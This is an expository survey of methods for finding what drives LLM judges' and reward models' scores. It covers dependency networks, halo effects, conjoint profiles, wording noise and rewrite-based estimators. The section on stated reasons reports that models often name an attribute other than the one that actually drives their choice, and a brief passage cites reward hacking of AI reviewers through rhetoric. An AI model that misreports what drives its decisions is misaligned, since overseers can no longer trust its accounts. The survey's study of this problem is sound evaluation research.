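Kenett, Tumminello and colleagues (2010) developed the underlying method in *Dominating Clasp of the Financial Sector Revealed by Partial Correlation Analysis* to find which companies' shares drive the correlations among all the others. They found that financial firms were the most influential of 300 large companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 2001 to 2003. Jenny and colleagues used a version called the *activity dependency network* (ADN), which they chose for its simplicity.

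The calculation starts with the ordinary correlation $C_{ik}$ between every pair of attributes. The formula in the previous section then gives the partial correlation $PC_{ik}^{\,j}$, which is the correlation between $i$ and $k$ after removing the part of each that a third attribute $j$ explains.

The difference $C_{ik} - PC_{ik}^{\,j}$ measures how much the correlation between $i$ and $k$ falls after controlling for $j$. Kenett and colleagues use this difference because a small partial correlation is ambiguous by itself. Either $j$ may account for the correlation, or $i$ and $k$ may have been barely correlated to begin with.

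The *dependency* of $i$ on $j$ is the average of these differences:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\left(C_{ik} - PC_{ik}^{\,j}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of attributes and the term for $k = i$ is always zero. The network has an arrow from $j$ to $i$ with this weight. A correlation is the same in both directions, but $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$ usually differ, as *Global and Local Features of Semantic Networks*, which applies the measure to Hebrew word associations, points out.

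Suppose we have only three attributes, and across many speeches clarity and respect correlate at 0.6, clarity and score at 0.8, and respect and score at 0.48. To find the dependency of the score on clarity, we remove clarity from the correlation between the score and respect:

$$\frac{0.48 - 0.8 \times 0.6}{0.6 \times 0.8} = 0.$$

The whole correlation disappears, so the difference is 0.48 and the dependency is 0.48/2 = 0.24. For the dependency of clarity on the score, we remove the score from the correlation between clarity and respect:

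$$\frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.48}{0.6 \times 0.877} \approx 0.41.$$

The difference is now 0.19 and the dependency about 0.095. Doing the same for every pair gives the full network.

| | on clarity | on respect | on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency of clarity | | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| Dependency of respect | 0.24 | | 0.095 |
| Dependency of score | 0.24 | 0.035 | |

The arrow from clarity to score is two and a half times as strong as the arrow back, but the same numbers fit at least two causal explanations, and clarity drives the score in only one of these two. In the first, each extra standard deviation of clarity adds 0.6 standard deviations to respect and 0.8 to the score. In the second, the model first produces an overall rating of the speaker, which is the score, and this affects its clarity rating. Each extra standard deviation of score adds 0.8 standard deviations to clarity, and each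 extra standard deviation of clarity adds 0.6 to respect.

All three correlations, and therefore the network, are the same in both worlds. But making a speech clearer would raise its score in the first world and leave it unchanged in the second. In both worlds, clarity has the strongest outgoing arrows because it accounts for the correlation between the other two attributes.

The arrows in an ADN can point the wrong way. Suppose the score depends only on humour and clarity, which are unrelated to each other, and correlates at 0.6 with humour and 0.8 with clarity. Nothing confounds these correlations, so they equal the true effects in standard deviations. But the dependency of the score is −0.1 on humour and −0.2 on clarity, while the dependency of each attribute on the score is 0.5. A network with only the strongest arrows would therefore show the score driving the two attributes that determine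 it. This happens because two unrelated causes become related once we know their result. For example, a speech with a high score and little humour must be very clear.

The weights also depend on which attributes the researchers included. If we add a fourth attribute, civility, to the first example and give it the same correlations with clarity and score as respect has, the dependency of the score on clarity rises from 0.24 to 0.32, although the model rates speeches exactly as before. The debate list includes respectfulness, decorum, civil discourse, respect for the venue and respect for diverse opinions. An attribute that accounts for the score's correlation with one of these will probably be credited for the others as well.

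Kenett and colleagues warn that partial correlation does not measure causality, although they think it can rule out some causal explanations. The debate ratings raise a further difficulty because each came from a separate query, so the model's clarity rating could not have influenced its score. An arrow from clarity to score therefore has to refer to something inside the model during the scoring query. Jenny and colleagues read it that way, as the effect of the model's perception of clarity on its perception of the score, but the data contain only the model's ratings, not measurements of those perceptions.

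### What the correlations and the network showed

The score correlated at 0.43 with being a Democrat, but the figure varied widely among the four questions that make up the score.

| Question about the speaker's arguments | Correlation with being a Democrat |
|---|---|
| What is their quality? | 0.47 |
| How well does the speaker argue? | 0.38 |
| Do they raise the chance of winning the election? | 0.35 |
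| Do they improve the debate? | 0.17 |

Jenny and colleagues conclude that correlation alone gives an unreliable estimate of bias. Some of the variation may be noise rather than a difference in bias, because a question the model answers less consistently will correlate less with everything. The question about improving the debate also had the weakest correlation with clarity, at 0.31, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the other three.

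Neither of the two networks Jenny and colleagues show has a direct arrow between party and score. They take this as a sign that correlations may exaggerate the bias, and suggest that much of the gap may come from attributes associated with party. This is plausible, but the missing arrow is poor evidence for it. They drew only the strongest connections, to keep the graphs readable, so party's weight may just be smaller than those shown. Also, a party label that raised the score directly but wasn't closely tied to the other attributes would have a low weight in any ADN, as humour did in the example above.

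Jenny and colleagues also publish each attribute's correlation with party and with the score, so readers can calculate the party–score correlation that remains after controlling for one attribute at a time.

| Attribute controlled for | Its correlation with being a Democrat | Its correlation with the score | Remaining party–score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.43 |
| Decorum | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
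| Positive impact on the poor | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| How pro-Democratic the speaker is | 0.95 | 0.49 | −0.13 |

Controlling for how much the speaker's proposals would help the poor removes two thirds of the correlation. If Democrats propose more for the poor and the model rewards such proposals, then policy is a mediator and accounts for most of the gap. But the model also supplied this rating, and it may have assumed that a proposal would help the poor because a Democrat made it. In that case, the rating contains some of the party bias, and controlling for it hides that bias. The last row is even less informative because the pro-Democratic rating almost matches party, so few speakers from different parties share a rating and can be compared.

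In the second network, the score is linked mainly to formal qualities such as objectivity, accessibility and coherence, and empathy seems to matter little. Jenny and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the gap, because a model that ignores attributes associated with one party will treat the parties differently without favouring either as such. That is true in general, but ignoring empathy when scoring arguments would narrow the gap, because the model rated Democrats as much more empathetic (the correlation is 0.74) and they would lose that advantage.

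### Perturbing a stated value

To check the network, Jenny and colleagues gave the model the same slice and speaker as before, along with a value for one attribute, and asked it to return that attribute and the score together. They did this twice, with the stated value 0.1 above and 0.1 below the model's original rating $v$, and took the difference:

$$\text{effect on the score} = S(v + 0.1) - S(v - 0.1),$$

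where $S$ is the score that the model returns for a given stated value. If the model had originally rated a speaker's clarity at 0.7, for instance, the two prompts would state 0.8 and 0.6. Scores of 0.75 and 0.65 would then give an effect of 0.1.

This is an intervention, because the two prompts differ only in the stated number and, at temperature 0, almost any difference between the scores must come from it. Jenny and colleagues did not change the speech, so in both prompts the model receives the same words, along with a claim that they are clearer or less clear than it had previously rated them. The result is the effect of that claim, which equals the effect of clarity only if the model responds to the claim as it would to a clearer speech.

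A stated clarity of 0.8 may also affect the score because the model treats it as evidence about other things, such as how well prepared and persuasive the speaker is, as with the prices in Gui and Toubia's experiment. The perturbation results would then reproduce the associations between attributes that the model has learnt, and would resemble a correlation network even if clarity had no effect of its own.

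The number may also act as an *anchor*, meaning that a judge's answer moves towards a figure it has just seen, whatever that figure refers to. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) separates some of the possible causes. According to its subtitle, prior scores compromise the independence of an evaluation. The judge scores a piece of work from 0 to 5 under three prompts. The first gives no history, the second says that the work is a revision, and the third adds an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Because the earlier score is random, it is unrelated to the quality of the work and should not affect the judgement. The design does not completely isolate the effect of that score, since the third prompt also differs from the second in the attempt number and in how it presents the history.

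The debate study had no comparable control. One control would be to state a value for something irrelevant to the quality of an argument, such as how early in the alphabet the speaker's name comes. If raising that value by 0.2 changed the score as much as raising the stated clarity did, the number itself would probably be the cause. Another control would be to make the speech itself clearer and leave all ratings out of the prompt, although rewording alone can also change a rating.

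The comparison between perturbation and the network was also limited. It consists of one figure, in which Jenny and colleagues see clear similarities between the two measures, but they give no statistic for how closely the two agree. The figure covers only one target for each method, and the targets differ slightly. The perturbation results are for the question of how well the speaker argues, while the correlations and ADN weights are for the average of all four questions. To show that the ADN improves on plain correlation, the perturbation results would have to match the ADN more closely than they match the correlations, which is hard to judge by eye.

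Jenny and colleagues explain that cost prevented them from checking whole networks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes. With 103 attributes there are 10,506 ordered pairs, each of which needs two queries for every speaker in every slice. That is about 200 times as many queries as the original ratings took, or roughly $65,000 at the same price per query, which explains why they did not build a perturbation version of the network. But perturbing every attribute with the score as the only target would have taken about twice as many queries as the original ratings, or some $640, so they could have afforded a numerical comparison for the score.

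The method also cannot test the link between party and ratings that prompted the study, because party is a category and has no value to raise by 0.1. Swapping the speakers' names or party labels would have tested more directly whether the model favours Democrats as such. Jenny and colleagues say they would like to vary the speaker's name and background, among other things, in future work.

Their other check was a *bootstrap*, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the same data to see how much the result varies. They computed the network on 2,000 resamples, averaged the weights and checked how often the strongest links in the average network were also among the strongest in the individual resamples.

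| Strongest links considered | Average weight | Average share that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 85% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 90% |

The weights varied little between resamples, with standard deviations below 0.03. These figures suggest that the strongest links are not due to chance in the particular sample, but they do not show whether the links are causal. In the three-attribute example, a large enough set of speeches would give dependencies close to 0.24 and 0.095 in nearly every resample, whether clarity drives the score or the score drives clarity.

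### Whether the ratings share a general impression

One model supplied both the score and the ratings of every measured attribute, so a halo effect could have produced many of the links. Suppose that no attribute affects any other, but a shared impression of the speaker makes every pair of ratings correlate at $c$. Controlling for a third rating leaves a correlation of $c/(1+c)$, so in a large network every dependency is close to

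$$c - \frac{c}{1+c} = \frac{c^2}{1+c}.$$

For $c = 0.5$ the weight is 0.17, which is more than the average for the 1,000 strongest links in the debate network. For $c = 0.72$ it is 0.30, the average for the ten strongest. Weights as large as those in the debate study can therefore arise without any attribute affecting another.

The August 2026 essay-scoring audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, gives some idea of how much of the correlation between ratings is halo. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, following a plan the author had fixed before collecting the data. The raw scores for different competencies correlated strongly, at 0.48 to 0.79 depending on the model. But students who are good at one aspect of writing tend to be good at others, and the human scores for the same essays also correlated at 0.64. After a statistical model had accounted for general quality,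 the average correlation for the LLM judges fell to 0.26. The audit concludes that real differences in ability account for most of the raw correlation, so the raw correlation is not evidence of halo by itself.

The audit leaves open whether LLM judges or trained human raters have the larger halo. In the planned analysis, the judges' halo seemed larger, at 0.26 compared with an average of 0.15 for trained raters who had scored different essays in English. As the previous section described, the result reversed when the models scored the same English essays on the same traits as those raters. The estimates also depended heavily on which raters the statistical model included. The same human raters had halos of 0.00 to 0.26 when it included only humans, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges.

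If debates resemble essays in this respect, most of the correlation between ratings is probably real, because politicians who are clear also tend to be well prepared and coherent. That would make the ratings more credible as descriptions of the speakers, but it wouldn't make the network better evidence about causes. Preparation would confound any estimate of the effect of clarity, just as a halo effect would.

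The audit also tested asking for each competency in a separate query as a remedy. This roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 across six of the cheaper models, and the halo fell in five of them. Jenny and colleagues used separate queries for the ratings behind their network, which should have limited the problem there. But in the perturbation test, they asked for the attribute and the score in the same response. A shared impression could therefore have affected the perturbation results more than the network they were meant to check.

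Separate queries do not ensure that a model's ratings reflect what people mean by each attribute. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the open models Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with one criterion per prompt. To test whether a rater distinguished the criteria, they measured how closely its scores for different criteria agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, close to the 0.05 for human experts and far below the 0.45 for crowd workers, who gave each summary similar scores on all four criteria.

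But the models grouped the criteria differently than the experts did. Consistency and fluency were positively correlated in the experts' scores (0.43) but negatively correlated in Gemma's (−0.42). Gemma's highest correlation was between coherence and fluency (0.53), which were weakly negatively correlated in the experts' scores (−0.17). A network built from Gemma's ratings would therefore have different links from one built from the experts' ratings of the same summaries, even with the same labels and definitions.

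Haldar and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, using a tool that breaks it down into separate features, and picked out the features active mainly on good summaries or mainly on bad ones. In Gemma, coherence and relevance shared more of these features than any other pair of criteria, including coherence and fluency. The evidence comes from two models and a single position in the prompt, just before the score. They conclude that correlations between a judge's scores do not reveal which criteria the judge separates internally. Jenny and colleagues assumed the opposite when they treated a network of correlated ratings as a picture of ChatGPT's internal decision process.

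## Choices between profiles whose attributes are assigned at random

The debate study used real speeches, in which clear speakers also tend to be well prepared. Researchers can avoid such associations by giving the model a *profile* instead, a short list of attributes whose values they draw at random. A drug's profile, for instance, might list its efficacy as high and its safety as low. Because each attribute has its own field, researchers can change one without altering the others or rewriting any prose.

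### Conjoint experiments

Marketing researchers have used *conjoint analysis* since the early 1970s to find out which features of a product matter to customers. Respondents rate or choose between profiles that each combine several attributes. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), worked out when such experiments measure causal effects.

In one of their examples, 311 people compared pairs of fictitious candidates for US president. Each profile had eight attributes, including religion, education, income and age. These allow 186,624 different profiles, of which the respondents rated at most 3,466, so the data are far too thin to compare one particular candidate with another. Hainmueller and colleagues instead estimate the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the effect of changing one attribute, averaged over the values of all the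 others:

$$\text{AMCE} = \sum_z p(z)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[R(w_1, z)] - \mathbb{E}[R(w_0, z)]\Big).$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are two levels of the attribute, $z$ is a combination of values for everything else, and $p(z)$ is the share of cases with that combination. When respondents choose between two profiles, $z$ includes the attributes of the competing profile, and $R$ is 1 if they choose the profile in question and 0 if they don't.

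If the researcher draws every attribute independently, candidates with and without an Ivy League degree have the same mix of ages, religions and incomes on average, so a simple difference in mean ratings estimates the degree's causal effect. Candidates with an Ivy League degree received ratings 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than candidates with no degree. The same calculation on real politicians would not estimate a causal effect.

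The result also requires that answers do not depend on earlier profiles or on which profile comes first. With a language model, researchers can prevent earlier profiles from influencing answers by sending each comparison in a separate request, and they can balance the effect of order by showing each pair in both orders.

An AMCE depends on the mix of profiles in the experiment. In a second example, respondents chose which of two immigrants to admit to the United States. Being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of admission by 22 percentage points among immigrants with no plans to look for work, but by only 7 among those with a job contract. An experiment with more contract holders would find a smaller average effect. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest making all combinations equally common by default. They also warn that researchers could choose frequencies that produce the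 effect they want.

The immigrant experiment left out combinations that seemed too unrealistic, such as a research scientist with no formal education. This made education and profession correlated, so a simple difference in means between education levels would have included some of the effect of profession. Hainmueller and colleagues instead compared education levels within each profession and averaged the results.

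### Inferring a model's priorities from its choices

Freedman and Toni (2026) used a similar design in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* to test whether language models can report what drives their own choices. Each problem offers two options, A and B, with four attributes that can be low, medium or high. In the drug problems, the attributes are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model must pick the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. Other problems concern public policies and software. The model replies with a letter and the attribute most important to its choice.

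For each topic, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit a statistical model and another 100 to test it. Every problem appeared in two attribute orders and with the options in both orders, and each language model answered each version three times. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with little or no reasoning before the answer and one with more.

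The statistical model is a logistic regression,

$$P(\text{A}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f\Big),$$

where $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is ahead of B on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2, and $\beta_f$ is the weight of that attribute. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The product $\beta_f d_f$ is the attribute's contribution to the choice, and the attribute that contributes most to the predicted option is the *inferred driver*.

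Suppose the weights are 1.0 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for durability. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on durability, the contributions are 1.0, 1.6 and −1.0. If $\beta_0$ is zero, they add up to 1.6, so the model should choose A about 83% of the time. Safety is the inferred driver, even though efficacy has the largest weight, because the drugs differ more on safety than on efficacy.

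The regression matched 80.4% of the language models' choices on the test problems. Giving all attributes equal weight matched 69.2%, and choosing the option that is ahead on more attributes matched 63.4%. The models therefore weigh the attributes fairly consistently but not equally. Two more flexible equations, one of which let the attributes interact, did almost no better than the regression.

### How keeping only trade-offs creates correlations

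Freedman and Toni kept only pairs in which each option is better on at least one attribute, so every problem involves a trade-off. This filter removes some of the independence that random assignment provides. If A is ahead on efficacy, safety and adherence, it must be behind on durability, or the pair would have been excluded. When all levels are equally likely, the filter gives the differences on any two attributes a correlation of about −0.19.

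That is enough to make single-attribute estimates misleading. Suppose a model's preference for A is exactly a weighted sum of the differences in efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. The omitted-variable formula gives the slope from regressing the preference on each difference alone.

| Attribute | True weight | Slope when it is the only attribute in the equation |
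|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 4 | 2.9 |
| Safety | 3 | 1.7 |
| Durability | 2 | 0.5 |
| Adherence | 1 | −0.7 |

Better adherence makes this model more likely to choose a drug, yet it chooses drugs with better adherence less often, because they tend to be worse on attributes that matter more. A regression with all four attributes recovers the true weights, since the filter depends only on differences that are already in the equation. This works only if the equation has the right form, so it matters that Freedman and Toni got similar results with the more flexible equations.

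### Stated reasons compared with inferred drivers

The attribute the language model named matched the inferred driver in 61.0% of responses. Freedman and Toni also asked the same model, in a separate request, to score how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute among those on which the options differed matched the inferred driver about as often.

| Topic | Choices that the regression matched | Named attribute matched the driver | Highest-scoring attribute matched the driver |
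|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The match for the named attribute ranged from 36.8% (GPT-5-nano on software, with little reasoning) to 85.2% (GPT-5-mini on policies, with more reasoning). More reasoning improved the match for the GPT and Qwen models on every topic, but worsened it for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict.

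The 61.0% is hard to interpret on its own because it refers to the driver of the *predicted* choice, and the regression predicts the wrong option about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a model that names an advantage of the option it actually chose cannot match, even if its report is accurate. Other matches are easy because, if all levels are equally likely, a given option is ahead on only one attribute in 56% of trade-off pairs, and naming any advantage of that option is then enough.

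A mismatch also means little when the top two attributes contribute almost equally to a choice. Freedman and Toni therefore sorted the cases by margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the model's choice. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest margins and 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. This suggests that many of the disagreements are near-ties, but some remain when one attribute clearly dominates.

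As a check, Freedman and Toni replaced durability in the drug problems with an irrelevant attribute, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3% of responses, and the regression identified them as the driver in at most 1.6%. So neither method selects attributes arbitrarily.

A mismatch could mean that the language model misreported its reasons or that the regression misidentified them. Perturbation can help show which. Freedman and Toni either removed an attribute from both profiles or set it to medium in both, then asked the model to choose again. They tested GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all with little or no reasoning. Attributes with larger regression weights generally had larger effects when perturbed. Ranking the attributes by weight and by effect gave the same order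 for Ministral. For Qwen, only two attributes with nearly equal weights swapped places.

In 314 cases, the named attribute differed from the driver that the regression inferred for the model's actual choice.

| Attribute perturbed | Choice changed after dropping it | Choice changed after equalising it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred driver | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Named attribute | 36.0% | 30.6% |

When the regression and the model's own account disagreed, the regression was therefore a better guide to what would change the choice. Both perturbations gave this result, which strengthens the finding because a model can guess the value of a dropped field, as Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers did, but has nothing to guess when the field is equalised.

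Some of these choices would have changed without any perturbation. Across the main study, two answers to the same problem, obtained by changing the order or sampling again, disagreed 27% of the time. This baseline is rough because it covers all the models and includes changes of order. But the rates for the attribute that the model called most important are not far above it, so that attribute may have had little effect in these cases.

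Freedman and Toni found a similar gap in problems about protecting a hospital from cyberattacks, which had six attributes instead of four. The regression matched 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, but the named attribute matched the driver in only 64.4% and 56.0% of responses, respectively. This time, the driver was based on the actual choice.

### Attribute values and the wording around them

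The prompt that presents each profile also contains a question, labels and an instruction about how to answer. If these parts are the same for every profile, they can't confound a comparison between attribute levels, but they can change how much an attribute matters. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) measures this effect. The current version of the study covers four recent open-weight models and choices between flights, hotels and smartphones.

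In one question, the model chooses between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Mohammadi reads the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there is no sampling noise. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 59%. Adding four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's from 44% to 53%.

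The flight questions use all sixteen combinations of two prices and two travel times for the two flights. Only two of the sixteen are trade-offs, in which one flight is cheaper and the other is faster. Those two alone would not be enough to separate the effect of price from that of travel time, because the cheaper flight is the slower one in both.

Mohammadi uses Shapley values in two ways to compare the effects of attributes and wording. The *edit game* uses ten changes of wording or layout, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", and one change of attribute, a $150 change in the price of one flight. The model answers the question under all 2,048 combinations of these changes. The Shapley value of each change is its average effect on the *log-odds* of the answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's.

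In the *word game*, the contributors are the 49 pieces of a single flight question, mostly individual words. Mohammadi replaces the words with underscores, then restores the pieces one at a time, in 1,000 random orders. The *attribute share* is the fraction of all credit, ignoring sign, that goes to the two prices and two travel times. The table gives medians over the sixteen flight questions.

| Model | Edit game: credit for the price change divided by total credit for the ten edits | Word game: attribute share |
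|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1.4 | 19.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | 1.1 | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.2 | 26.3% |

For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the questions. For the Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions. A single edit usually mattered much less than the price change. For example, Muse Glimmer's median credit was 1.51 for the price change and 0.33 for the most influential edit.

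In ten of the sixteen questions, one flight is better on price, travel time or both, and worse on neither. Every model gave that flight a probability above 90%, even though the attribute shares make it look as if the models barely use the prices and travel times. Muse Glimmer's share, for example, is 8.6%, close to the 8.2% that four pieces out of 49 would get if all pieces counted equally.

The shares are low partly because the word game averages over prompts with many missing words, where a price on its own means little. Removing any one of the two prices or two travel times from the complete example question shifted Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.5 to 2.3, but none of the four had a Shapley value above 0.37. The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, it rose from 19.1% to 40.8% when the prompt was divided into ten larger pieces, and to 64.7% when everything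 except the four values counted as one piece.

The word game is therefore of limited use for explaining why a model rates some inputs above others. In Muse Glimmer's answer to the example question, the word "or" in the instruction received more credit than either price. That word is in every question, so it cannot by itself explain why the model picks the cheaper flight in one question and the more expensive flight in another.

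The edit game is more relevant to attribute effects because it shows how they vary with wording. Raising the price of flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits. The edits shrank the effect by about a quarter without changing its direction.

Smaller effects can reverse when the wording changes. When Mohammadi wrote that the cheaper flight "costs only $200", Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing it rose from 44% to 53%. Mohammadi then tried the same cue in all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. An experimenter who tested only the original wording would have found a framing effect that disappears or reverses in most of the other wordings. One remedy is to randomize the wording too, which averages the effect over wordings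 as an AMCE averages over the other attributes.

### From profiles to ordinary prose

A profile states attributes that a reader of ordinary prose has to judge. The field "Safety: high" gives the model both the attribute and its level. A model that gives a lot of weight to a stated level of clarity may still fail to recognise clear writing in an essay, or may mistake short sentences for it. The stated values in the debate study had the same limitation. The regression can also only find drivers among the profile's fields, and listing an attribute may make the model pay more attention to it than it otherwise would.

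Random assignment also removes the natural associations between attributes. This makes the effects easier to estimate, but the experiment cannot show how misleading a correlation would be in real texts, because that depends on which attributes occur together in those texts.

The researcher has to choose whether to include combinations of attributes that never occur in practice. If the experiment includes them, the AMCE partly reflects the model's response to strange cases, though the researcher can reduce this problem afterwards by giving realistic profiles more weight. If the experiment leaves them out, it provides no direct evidence about them. The immigrant experiment, for example, left out profiles that combined low education with a high-skilled profession, so its estimated effects of low education apply only to people outside those professions.

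With prose, the researcher may not have this choice. Any value can go in any field of a profile, but some combinations of text attributes are impossible, such as a ten-word answer that contains three worked examples.

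## Rewritten responses as a test of reward models

Most reward models score ordinary prose rather than profiles, so a perturbation test needs rewritten text. In Reber and colleagues' Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), a language model rewrites each response twice, because a single rewrite usually changes more than the attribute under study. They found that RATE and naive differences often gave different results, including for how much reward models favour long answers.

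### Three estimators

Suppose we want to know how much a reward model favours positive sentiment. We start with a set of responses labelled positive or negative. We ask a rewriter (GPT-4o in these experiments) to reverse the sentiment of each response and change nothing else. We then give it its own output and ask it to reverse the sentiment again.

Let $x_i$ be the original response, $x_i'$ the rewrite and $x_i''$ the rewrite of the rewrite. The first rewrite reverses the original's sentiment, and the second restores it. The naive difference uses only the originals, while the other two estimators compare versions of the same response.

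| | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(x_i) - R(x_i')$ | $R(x_i') - R(x_i)$ |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | $R(x_i'') - R(x_i')$ | $R(x_i') - R(x_i'')$ |

Each entry is the reward of the rewrite with the attribute minus the reward of the rewrite without it. RATE does not use the reward of the original response.

RATE averages these differences separately for the $n_1$ responses that have the attribute and the $n_0$ that lack it. This gives $\hat\tau_1$, the effect on the treated, and $\hat\tau_0$, the effect on the untreated. The overall estimate weights them by the number of responses:

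$$\hat\tau = \frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}\,\hat\tau_1 + \frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}\,\hat\tau_0.$$

Which of the two averages we need depends on the question. A developer worried that a model in training will learn to pad its short answers needs the average effect on short answers, while the average effect on long answers shows how much length contributed to the scores of existing long answers.

### A worked example with typos

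To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel. Typos should lower the reward, but the first letter should not affect it. Reber and colleagues print the scores of two reviews.

| Review | Starts with a vowel | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With typos in 30% of words | Yes | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Without added typos | No | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

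The first review opens with "It wsa great to see". GPT-4o removed the opening vowel by starting with "Great", but it also corrected the typos. The second rewrite restored "It was" and kept the correct spelling.

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly counts the two-point effect of the typos as an effect of the opening vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both versions have correct spelling.

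For the second review, the single rewrite gives 0 and the double rewrite gives −0.1. Across both reviews, the estimated effect of an opening vowel is −2.4 by the naive difference, −1.0 by single rewrites and −0.05 by double rewrites.

### Why the errors cancel

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may correct every typo or only some of them, as long as it is equally likely to correct them whether it is adding an opening vowel or removing one. The second is that these changes affect the reward independently of everything else, so that the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the attribute and on properties that rewrites never alter, such as the topic, and another that depends on properties that rewrites may alter, such as spelling.

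Let $A_1$ and $A_0$ be the first part with and without the attribute. Let $B(e)$ be the second part, where $e$, $e'$ and $e''$ are the alterable properties of the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite. For a response that has the attribute,

$$R(x'') - R(x') = (A_1 - A_0) + \big[B(e'') - B(e')\big].$$

Under the first assumption, $e'$ and $e''$ come from the same distribution, so the term in brackets averages zero and only the true effect remains. The single-rewrite estimate has $B(e) - B(e')$ in place of that term, which compares the original's spelling with the rewriter's. This difference need not average zero, and in the typo example it is −2.

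Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions RATE is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof also requires bounded rewards and a random sample from a population that includes both kinds of response. They present the theorem as evidence that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some situations.

### When the errors do not cancel

Length can break the first assumption, because shortening a text may delete facts that lengthening cannot restore. Suppose a reward model gives one point per fact and ignores length. Suppose also that the rewriter drops one fact whenever it shortens a text, and adds words but no facts when it lengthens one.

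| Original | Facts in original | Facts in rewrite | Facts in rewrite of rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The true effect of length is 0. The double rewrite correctly gives 0 for the long original, where both rewrites lack the same fact. For the short original, the double rewrite gives the wrong effect, while the single rewrite would have given 0. With equal numbers of long and short originals, both methods give 0.5.

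The errors can also build up from one rewrite to the next. RATE compares a text the model has rewritten once with one it has rewritten twice. If each pass smooths the prose enough to add 0.1 points to the score, the estimated effect will be 0.1 too high for responses that have the attribute and 0.1 too low for those that lack it. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two groups are the same size.

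*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two model-written rewrites of the same scientific manuscript, one positive and one negative. Unintended changes that differ between the two rewrites would still bias the result.

The second assumption fails if the attribute affects the reward more in some texts than in others. Suppose a reward model adds a point for a positive tone in well-spelled text but not in text full of typos. In a dataset of badly spelled responses, changing only the tone would have no effect. But if the rewriter also corrects the spelling, RATE compares two well-spelled versions and estimates an effect of 1.

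RATE also depends on the rewriter successfully changing the attribute back. In one example, the original helpful answer lists five hit songs from the 2000s with their chart positions. The unhelpful rewrite says only that it will give some songs. The second rewrite, which should be helpful again, is more cheerful but still contains no songs. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the study, scores the three versions 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043, while the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.009 because the second rewrite did not restore the missing content.

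Reber and colleagues recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the target attribute changes as intended. Off-target changes are easier to miss this way, so they also suggest comparing the distribution of rewards before and after reversing the sentiment twice. If the rewriter changed only sentiment, the two distributions should match. On a set of chatbot responses, the distribution had clearly shifted.

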